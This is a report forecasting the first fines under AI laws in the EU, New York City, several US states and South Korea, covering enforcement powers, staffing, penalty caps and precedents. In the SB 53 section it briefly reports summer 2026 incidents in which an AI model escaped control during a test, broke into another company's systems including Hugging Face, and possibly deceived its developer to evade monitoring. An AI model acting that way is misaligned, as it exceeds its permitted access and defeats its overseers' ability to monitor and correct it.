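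The Commission says that providers of the most advanced models "must comply" from 2 August 2025, a year before its enforcement powers began. The Future of Life Institute's explainer calls that year an "adjustment period" but also states that the obligations were already in force. The Act postponed only enforcement, and the five-year limitation period runs from the day of the conduct, with no exception for conduct before August 2026.

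A limitation period cannot create a power to fine, though, and a provider fined for conduct before August 2026 would have a serious objection. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. Article 101 did not apply until that month, so the provider could argue that no fine applied to its earlier conduct. The Commission could reply that the EU published both the duties and the maximum fine in 2024, so providers knew what they were risking. No court is known to have decided the point under the AI Act, but in the Austrian betting café case, the court objected that the authority had included conduct from before it could fine companies directly.

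The Commission can largely avoid this problem by choosing a breach that continued after 2 August 2026. If a company's risk assessment was inadequate in July and still inadequate in September, the Commission can fine it for the failure in September. The size of the fine depends partly on how long the breach lasted, so a cautious Commission might count only the time since 2 August and set a smaller fine. A fine for a break-in that began and ended in July would be much easier to challenge in court.

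Fines for poor answers do not raise the same difficulty, because all of OpenAI and Anthropic's replies to the formal requests came after the fining power began. Before the powers took effect, companies gave the AI Office information voluntarily, so a poor answer did not breach any formal request.

### How many people enforce the rules

Reports give very different impressions of the AI Office's size. Before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen said in a parliamentary answer that the office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, says the unit that evaluates models has 36 people.

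The two figures probably describe the same unit, since evaluating models is central to the safety unit's work and a few vacancies, departures or support staff could account for the difference. So 36 is a reasonable count of the technical specialists, but not of everyone who works on enforcement. Imposing a fine also takes lawyers, and the Commission set up a separate unit for regulation and compliance when it organised the AI Office in 2024.

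Even so, the office is small for the job. It has about 40 specialists for the more than 30 companies replying to its requests, and the same people may also have to evaluate new models and follow up on incidents. They can get help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, the Scientific Panel and outside experts, but most panel members are academics with other jobs.

The shortage probably limits the number of cases more than it delays the first one. The Commission can put its best people on OpenAI and Anthropic if it treats those cases as a priority, but it would then have fewer people for the other companies. Thirty requests for information are therefore unlikely to lead to anywhere near 30 proceedings.

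### What signing the code of practice changes

Providers can show how they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed it. PPC Land reported that Meta declined.

Signing the code does not protect a company from a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments made in the code into account when it sets the amount. The article doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the fine, but the natural reading is that a company that made a real effort to keep them should pay less. A company that signed the code and then ignored it would have a weak claim to a reduction, and its signature might even help the Commission prove negligence, because the company could hardly claim it didn't know what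 it was supposed to do.

The code may matter more before a case reaches that stage. In its guidelines, the Commission promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" to supervision. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* adds that the AI Office will help providers comply, especially those that have signed. Signatories can therefore expect more informal discussion before officials use formal powers, and this will resolve some problems. The AI Act also allows a provider to offer commitments to reduce a risk, which the Commission can make binding. As with TikTok under the DSA, that could close a case without a fine.

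But signatories also give the AI Office more evidence to use in an investigation. The code requires providers of the most advanced models to document how they will manage serious risks and to report on each model. Officials can compare those documents with what happened in an incident, much as the Federal Reserve could use Deutsche Bank's signed statement about its own weaknesses. Meta has made no code commitments for officials to check, but it also has none that could reduce a fine, and it must still meet the Act's duties.

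## The EU AI Act's bans and labelling duties: national authorities and the AI Office

The AI Act regulates AI systems as well as models, so the first fine need not go to a model developer. AI systems are finished products, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The provider that develops a system has some duties, and the deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work, has others. National authorities enforce most of these rules. If their countries had passed the necessary laws, they could fine some breaches from August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine any model provider.

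### What can already lead to a fine

Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fines for AI systems in three tiers. The highest, for banned practices, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Most other breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and giving authorities incorrect or misleading information carries fines of up to €7.5 million or 1%. In each tier, the maximum is the higher of the two figures. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* points out that these are upper limits and that actual fines can be lower.

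A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans and changed several dates. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The table includes these changes.

| Duty | Binding from | Fines possible from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
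| Telling people that they are talking to an AI; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) | the same dates | €15 million or 3% |
| Bans on "nudification" systems and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
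| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and lending | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two figures, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A firm with a turnover of €4 million that used a banned system could pay at most €280,000, while a bank with a turnover of €4 billion could pay up to €280 million. For slightly larger companies, which the EU calls small mid-caps, the lower figure also applies to a marking breach but not to a breach of the nudification ban.

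That ban covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. A provider breaks it by selling a system made to produce such material. An ordinary image generator can also put its provider in breach if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) suggests steps such as training the system to refuse and filtering its output. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so generating an image by accident is not a breach.

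A case against an app whose maker advertises it as a way to undress people in photographs would be straightforward. A case against an ordinary image generator would be harder, because even if officials repeated the same request many times and counted the results, they would still have to judge whether the safeguards were reasonable. The same conduct may also be a crime, and countries must not punish anyone twice for the same conduct, as the Act's preamble notes. A criminal conviction could therefore rule out a fine under the Act in some cases.

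The marking duty requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. A missing mark is easy to detect, but whether a weak mark breaks the rule is more debatable, because marks have to be robust only as far as is technically feasible. If a mark disappears when someone crops the picture, the provider can argue that nobody yet knows how to make a better one.

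The duties for high-risk systems, the largest group, cannot lead to fines for another year. In the amendment's preamble, the European Union attributes the heavy burden on companies partly to late technical standards and partly to countries' delays in setting up their authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendment did not suspend the existing bans or move the general August 2026 date for the transparency duties. The national delays therefore gave companies no extra time to comply with either.

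### How many countries are ready

The Act itself gives the Commission the power to fine model providers, but Article 99 leaves each country to set its own penalty rules. The dates in the table are therefore the earliest possible ones. Before a country can fine anyone, its government has to appoint a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act there, and its parliament has to give that authority or a court the power to impose penalties.

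Governments had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. The European Commission warns in *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* that it may open infringement proceedings against a country that missed it. By September 2025, Ireland had appointed about 15 authorities and counted itself among the few countries that were fully ready, Euronews (2025) reported. Finland's supervision law followed in January 2026.

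By March 2026 the Commission's official list had a single contact point for eight of the 27 EU countries, according to a European Parliamentary Research Service count reported by the website Shadow AI Watch (2026). A contact point is the authority that represents a country when it has appointed several authorities. No later official total is known, nor is any official count of the countries that can impose a fine.

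Unofficial counts of the countries that have appointed authorities differ widely. In April 2026 another website, Agent Liability EU (2026), listed six as finished or nearly so: Cyprus, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Malta. It described three more as close and put the other 18, including France and Germany, further behind. Denmark must be among those 18, yet it had already appointed authorities for the bans, so the list at best counts the countries that had finished everything. The law firm CMS, by contrast, reports in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that every country complied. But 2,000 authorities would mean an average of 74 per country, five times as many as Ireland appointed. The figure probably includes many bodies that supervise products, banks or police forces under other laws.

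Denmark also shows why a count of "ready" countries can mislead. In February 2025 its digital minister proposed a law naming three authorities to enforce the bans (Olsen, 2025, *Skriftlig fremsættelse*). The resulting act covers only the bans, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), and the government planned to extend it as more of the AI Act came into force. It introduced a second bill, which lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026.

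When the transparency duties began in August, Denmark therefore had nobody to enforce them. The ministry hoped to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, chair of the country's Data Ethics Council, said that anyone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). An industry association objected that the government had put off its own work until the next parliamentary year when companies could not put off compliance.

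Denmark could thus punish an employer for using a banned system but not a company for publishing an unlabelled deepfake. Even if the bill passes later, a company fined in 2027 for a deepfake it published in autumn 2026 could object that no Danish penalty existed at the time. Model providers may object similarly to fines for conduct before August 2026.

### What the amendment moved to the AI Office

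National authorities can no longer act against some of the best-known AI products. Since the amendment, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, with some exceptions (FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*). ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. National authorities would still supervise a recruitment tool that a start-up built on OpenAI's model.

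This makes an early national fine on a well-known chatbot much less likely. Under the GDPR, Italy's Garante could fine OpenAI over ChatGPT on its own. Under the AI Act, a complaint that ChatGPT's images lack the required marks would go to the AI Office, which has about 40 technical specialists and is already busy with the model providers. A complaint about Grok's images under the new nudification ban would probably go there too, because Grok's developer also makes the underlying model. The Commission's existing Grok investigation is under the DSA, and the images that prompted it predate the ban, so a fine under the AI Act would need newer evidence.

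The AI Office can demand information, carry out inspections, appoint outside experts and impose fines, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Under *Article 75c*, which the amendment added, it must send the company preliminary findings before it adopts a non-compliance decision. The findings must explain the measures that the AI Office is considering taking or thinks the company should take. A company that breaks binding commitments also risks a non-compliance decision. The procedure closely resembles the DSA's, so there is little reason to expect it to be faster.

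One new power is the periodic penalty payment, which accumulates for as long as a breach continues. It can reach 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day, or up to €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. At that rate, the payments would total €600 million after 219 days, equal to the maximum fine for a marking breach (3% of annual turnover). The number of days is the same for any company to which the 3% cap applies.

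The Commission therefore has a stronger means of making OpenAI change ChatGPT than of making it change the underlying model, for which Article 101 seems to allow only fines. This gives officials a reason to frame a problem as a breach involving the chatbot where the facts allow it. Abreu Advogados adds that the AI Office's decisions on AI systems are public and that companies can challenge them at the Court of Justice. A fine involving the chatbot would be easier to confirm than one under Article 101, which contains no clear duty to publish.

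### First inspections but no confirmed fine

By 6 December 2026, 491 days after fines for banned practices became possible, no national authority was confirmed to have issued a fine under the AI Act. The only known national case work is Danish. In September 2026 Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, Denmark's agency for digital government, announced that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026). The industries it inspected included telemarketing.

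The inspections show that at least one authority is looking for breaches instead of waiting for complaints. But they finished more than a year after the fining power began, which is slow compared with the GDPR, under which Austria fined a betting café within four months.

A small fine elsewhere may have gone unnoticed. Portugal's authority did not publish its hospital decision at the time, and a similar decision in Lithuania or Malta could take months to reach the foreign press. ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* has a database of the national authorities, which is a good starting point for checking their websites.

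The shortage of authorities explains only part of the lack of fines. In the GDPR's first year, 39% of countries issued a fine. If four countries had been able to enforce the AI Act's bans for a full year, each with the same 39% chance of issuing a fine, the chance that none would have done so is 0.61⁴, or about 14%. With eight countries it falls to 2%. These figures assume that the authorities act independently, which is not quite true, but they suggest that the bans produce fewer cases than the GDPR does. That is plausible, because almost every business holds personal data and very few do anything that the AI Act bans.

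### Emotion recognition at work

Under the ban on emotion recognition at work, a small company could still be fined before any model developer. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page guide from Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, explains what counts as a breach. The system must infer emotions such as joy, sadness or embarrassment from biometric data such as a voice or facial expression. It must also be in use at a workplace or educational institution. The only exception is for medical or safety purposes, and the agency interprets it narrowly.

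A telemarketing firm with 30 employees might buy software that scores how enthusiastic its sales staff sound. The voice is biometric data, enthusiasm is hard to call anything but an emotion, and the staff are at work. An inspector could probably prove the breach from the product manual, the software's settings and a conversation with two or three employees. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported that the Commission's guidelines bar employers from using webcams or voice recognition to track employees' emotions.

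A case against OpenAI or Anthropic raises much harder questions, such as whether the Act covers testing. The telemarketing firm also has less money to spend on lawyers and less at stake. A national authority that opened a case against such a firm in early 2027 could finish it within months, while the Commission's quickest DSA or DMA case to end in a fine took 394 days.

But the firm has some defences. Tiredness and pain are physical states, not emotions, so a camera that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep is legal. Employers may also record movements and facial expressions if the software does not interpret them as emotions. A vendor could therefore claim that its product measures speaking speed or "energy", and the authority would have to show that the score is a judgement about mood. The ban protects people at work or in education, so it would not normally cover software that analyses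 only the customer's voice. However, the Act's transparency rules have required the firm to tell customers about such software since August 2026.

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so the first employer to be fined could also ask a court to read the ban more narrowly. Many employers would never be fined, because they could switch the software off when the inspector first called, and Article 99 allows countries to use warnings instead of fines. A cautious authority might well prefer a warning for a small firm that had misunderstood a new law. Schools may escape fines because each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

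Data protection law is probably the biggest obstacle to a fine under the AI Act. Software that analyses employees' voices processes their personal data, so the GDPR also covers it. Denmark's data protection authority made employee monitoring, including with AI, a priority for 2026, according to NJORD Law Firm's *The Danish Data Protection Agency Steps Up Supervision of Employee Monitoring*. But a different agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, is responsible for the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition (*Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*). If an employee of the telemarketing firm complained to the data protection authority instead, the case could end in a GDPR penalty without testing the AI Act's ban.

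## City and state AI laws in the United States

New York City has been able to enforce an AI law for longer than any European authority. Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants and candidates for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) gives 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. By 6 December 2026, 1,250 days later, there was no known fine under the law.

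### New York City's hiring law

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor compares the tool's results for people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, for example, the "impact ratio" for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a heavily biased tool can comply by publishing the result, although it may still be breaking discrimination law.

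The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is each failure to notify a candidate. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500), but that excludes penalties for failing to notify candidates. On the natural reading of the law, an employer that screened 1,000 people over several weeks without notifying them could owe up to about $1.5 million more.

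New York City has no list of employers that use hiring software and no central register of audits, whereas the SEC knew which firms had to file Form CRS.

Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance from outside. They drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, mostly companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for each employer's audit and notice for up to 30 minutes, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked the results and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. In total, they found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

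The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have used it in a way the law does not cover. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

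Publishing an audit can also be riskier than publishing nothing. American regulators have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, so a poor result could help someone sue the employer. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

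In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report a longer search that found more audits, but still not many. After hundreds of hours, they had found 116 by early November 2024, from about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some employers had overwritten an old audit by posting a new one at the same web address, so an official trying to prove an earlier breach might have to get the old version from the employer or an archive.

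### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the DCWP's first two years of enforcement. It called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies it checked, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches among the same companies.

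Those 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers that had published audits. The DCWP had therefore looked for breaches only among employers that had made some effort to comply, leaving out the much larger number that had posted nothing. The 17 potential breaches are weak evidence of how common violations are across the city.

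The DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the agency received only two in the period under review. One reason for the low number may be that complaints got lost. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

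Wright and colleagues attribute the reliance on complaints to the law, which they say does not let the DCWP investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the DCWP rarely attempts it. The law's text supports Timko and Schmidt, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations without requiring a complaint first. The DCWP cited limited resources.

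The DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including those to handle complaints better and check audits more closely. But it declined to set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints or to investigate all 17 potential breaches. Timko and Schmidt still expect stronger enforcement. Their firm advises employers on these audits, so it has a commercial interest in that forecast.

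A change of mayor is better evidence that a fine has become more likely. Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine to run the DCWP. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he built a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the DCWP now has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes the city's AI strategy as emphasising the enforcement of existing laws. The 1,250 days without a fine are therefore weaker evidence against a future fine than they would be if the same people were still in charge.

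### State laws in force in 2026

The table compares the city's law with three state laws already in force. No penalty under any of the four was known as of 6 December 2026.

| Law | Enforceable from | Enforcer | Cure period | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | 5 July 2023 | DCWP | none | up to $1,500 per violation, counted daily |
| Utah, Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | 1 May 2024 | Division of Consumer Protection | only by agreement with the state | up to $2,500 per violation |
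| Texas, TRAIGA | 1 January 2026 | attorney general | 60 days | up to $12,000 for a breach that can be cured, $200,000 for one that cannot |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | attorney general | none | up to $1 million per violation |

Utah's law requires a business to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if they clearly ask. Doctors and other licensed professionals have to disclose some uses without being asked. An official could check a chatbot's compliance in a few minutes, but the maximum fine is only $2,500, and a company can negotiate an agreement with the state that gives it time to fix problems.

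The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) bans a short list of harmful uses. For example, a company may not develop or deploy AI with the intention of encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. A biased result alone is not enough, because the attorney general would have to prove the company's intent. Proving intent was one of the difficulties that slowed the first American spoofing case. TRAIGA also allows penalties of up to $40,000 a day for a continuing breach.

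California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company publishes no framework, does not follow its own framework, makes certain false statements about risk, or misses the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is normally 15 days.

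The incidents of summer 2026 show how narrow SB 53's reporting duty is. Under the law, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a developer may not have to report an AI agent that escapes its control during a test and breaks into another company's systems. An escape without injuries could still count if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, or if it caused damage on a catastrophic scale. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's model might meet the deception test, depending on technical details.

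A company's failure to follow its own framework may be the easier breach to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model. The dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's own document, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less or by writing its promises more precisely.

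### New York, Illinois and Colorado in 2027

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers large developers of the most powerful models, and the state has opened registration for them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that reports an incident after ten days could meet California's deadline but miss New York's by a week. A late report would make a good first case because its timing is easy to check.

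Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so Illinois cannot penalize a developer for missing one before then. New York City's experience suggests that an audit requirement needs active enforcement, but Illinois will have only a few companies to check and will know who they are.

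Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, aimed at discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators first postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*). On 27 April a judge halted enforcement.

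The judge issued that order after xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked to suspend deadlines in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. They pointed out that legislators might soon replace the law. The judge did not find the law unconstitutional. The governor has since signed a replacement that concentrates on disclosure and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

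A penalty in Colorado is still unlikely for much of 2027. Weiser told the court that he did not intend to enforce the old law or any replacement until the state had finished writing detailed rules, as Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* reports. Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction, and enforcement stays on hold until 14 days after the court decides. If the final rules appear on 1 March 2027, xAI files on the last day and the court takes three months, enforcement could begin in mid-July. Conduct before that date would be safe from penalties. This estimate assumes that xAI continues its challenge and that the same timetable covers the replacement law.

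### Attorneys general and older laws

State attorneys general have already acted against AI companies without relying on these laws. Every state has a law against deceiving consumers, and the attorney general usually enforces it.

Texas used its consumer law against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a rate of severe "hallucinations", or invented statements, below 1 in 100,000. The attorney general's office concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. In September 2024 Pieces agreed to describe its products' accuracy and limits more fully, but it paid no penalty. Officials only had to compare an advertisement with the evidence behind it, as the SEC did with Delphia.

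In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included unfair lending decisions by its AI model. The state relied on its consumer-protection and fair-lending laws.

California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI in January 2026 over Grok's sexualised images. Within days he ordered the company to stop, citing laws on sexual images and unfair business practices. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 under rules on who may practise medicine, which predate chatbots, alleging that one of the company's chatbots had claimed to be a licensed doctor.

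Utah already had an AI law when it sued Snap in June 2025, partly over the company's My AI chatbot, but it relied on consumer and privacy laws.

A state often has an easier case under an older law. Texas can seek up to $10,000 per violation under its consumer law, almost as much as the $12,000 maximum for a curable breach of TRAIGA. It does not have to wait 60 days first, as it does under TRAIGA, and it can draw on decades of court decisions about what counts as deceptive. Consumer law also covers conduct from before 2026. An attorney general might still choose TRAIGA to set a precedent or to seek $200,000 for a breach that cannot be cured, but not just to punish a misleading claim.

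Some legislators have added AI rules to older laws. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to require notices about AI in employment decisions and to ban its discriminatory use from January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A forecasting question about "the first fine under a state AI law" should specify whether such amendments count.

### California's privacy law as a base rate

The California Consumer Privacy Act is a good comparison for the state AI laws because it was new, it applied to many technology companies, and the attorney general was at first its only public enforcer. Its duties took effect on 1 January 2020, and enforcement began on 1 July. The first public settlement came 784 days (almost 26 months) later, on 24 August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million.

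The attorney general alleged that Sephora had not told customers that it sold their data and had ignored the opt-out signals their browsers sent automatically. An investigator could check both allegations from outside the company. The state notified Sephora, which did not fix the problems within the 30-day cure period.

The cure period probably explains much of the wait. In July 2021 the attorney general reported that 75% of the businesses that received a notice had fixed the problem within 30 days. The others were still within their 30 days or under investigation, so the final share may have been higher. Counting only fines would miss all of the state's enforcement during those two years.

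A cure period matters most when an enforcer sends few notices. If each company has a 75% chance of fixing its breach, and the companies act independently, the chance that two notices produce no case is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. With ten notices it falls to 6%. A forecaster predicting the first penalty under TRAIGA should therefore try to find out how many notices Texas has sent. The company most likely to pay is one that disputes the breach or ignores the notice, which may not be the one that did the most harm.

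Settlements remained rare for two years after California stopped guaranteeing a 30-day cure period at the start of 2023. The next one, with the delivery company DoorDash, came in February 2024. California reached three settlements in all from 2022 to 2024, then six more in 2025.

The doubling overstates how much more active the attorney general became, because a second enforcer, the California Privacy Protection Agency, brought three of the six cases in 2025, including one against Honda. The attorney general brought the other three, as many as in the previous three years combined. An AI law with one enforcer may likewise produce very few cases for years, and then several in quick succession once the staff have experience or another agency starts enforcing it.

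A lag of 784 days from 1 January 2026 would put the first penalty under SB 53 or TRAIGA in late February 2028. SB 53 has no cure period and covers far fewer companies, which should make breaches easier to find but also rarer. Texas may also be faster than California. Texas's privacy law took effect on 1 July 2024, and the attorney general sued the insurer Allstate under it 196 days later. However, that was a lawsuit rather than a penalty, and no comparable case under TRAIGA was known by 6 December 2026, 339 days after the law took effect.

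### Elections and federal override

Most states elect their attorneys general, including Texas, California, New York and Colorado. That gives attorneys general a reason to bring cases that voters will notice. California announced the Sephora settlement 11 weeks before its attorney general faced an election, though one case is not enough to show that the election affected the timing.

Texas and Colorado will both get new attorneys general in January 2027, because neither Ken Paxton in Texas nor Weiser in Colorado ran for another term. Paxton's successor can bring a case that Paxton's office prepared, start again or lose interest. In Colorado, the change weakens the forecast that the state will not act before the rules are finished, because Weiser's statement to the court described his own intentions and he will no longer be in office. The court order would still protect companies where it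 applies.

Federal opposition is a larger risk to the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. The Colorado case appears to be the first such challenge since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The Justice Department argued that the law's disclosure duties forced companies to speak, that its discrimination rules required them to consider race and sex, and that compliance was too burdensome.

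The first argument could also threaten other states' laws, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require companies to publish information about their safety practices. Colorado's move to a disclosure-based law removes some of the objections but not this one. But courts have often allowed governments to require factual disclosures from businesses, so the Justice Department would be far from certain to win.

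Congress could override the state laws more completely. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The three main bills on frontier AI before Congress in early December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had passed by then. An override in 2027 is therefore not the most likely outcome.

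In Colorado, the lawsuit delayed enforcement without a ruling on the law, and legislators replaced the law while the case was open. The same could happen elsewhere, so a forecaster should allow for months of delay even if a state would probably win in court. Such a lawsuit would mainly delay penalties under AI laws. An attorney general could still sue an AI company for deceiving consumers, because neither the Colorado lawsuit nor the court's order affects ordinary consumer law.

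## South Korea and China: postponed fines and quick administrative orders

A lawsuit and unfinished rules have delayed penalties in Colorado, whereas South Korea's government announced in advance that it would delay them. The country's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces it, is deferring almost all investigations and fines for at least a year. By 6 December 2026, 318 days later, no investigation, corrective order or fine under the Act was known. China's rules on generative AI set no fines of their own, but Chinese officials have acted against thousands of AI products.

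### What the Korean law requires

A company that offers generative AI in South Korea must tell users in advance that it uses AI, and must label what the AI produces. A deepfake needs a label that people can clearly recognise. Other content may carry a machine-readable mark instead, but the company must then also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Foreign companies with Korean users have the same duties, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

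"High-impact" AI carries heavier duties. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines it as AI that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and that serves one of ten listed purposes, such as running nuclear facilities, screening job applicants or assessing pupils. The government can add other purposes by decree. Companies must check before launch whether a product is high-impact. If it is, they must have a risk management plan, a way to explain the product's results and people to supervise it, and keep records of all this for five years.

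Providers must also report to the ministry on how they assess and reduce the risks of AI systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, use cutting-edge technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights.

A large foreign provider with no office in South Korea must also appoint a representative there. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, this applies to companies with annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million Korean users a day.

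The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Only some breaches lead directly to a fine. The table follows Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) and a note by BKL, another Korean law firm.

| Breach | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance about generative or high-impact AI | Fine |
| Not appointing a required representative | Fine |
| Not labelling AI output | Corrective order, then a fine if the company ignores it |
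| Not meeting the duties for high-impact AI | Corrective order, then a fine if the company ignores it |

In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Lee (2026) uses Grok's sexualised images to show how little the law does for victims, and writes that xAI would face a fine of up to 30 million won for failing to label them as AI-generated. This probably overstates the risk, because xAI could avoid the fine by adding the label after a corrective order. Corrective orders work much like the cure period in California's privacy law.

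For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum Korean fine is 0.003% of revenue. The EU AI Act's 3% cap would allow a fine a thousand times as large.

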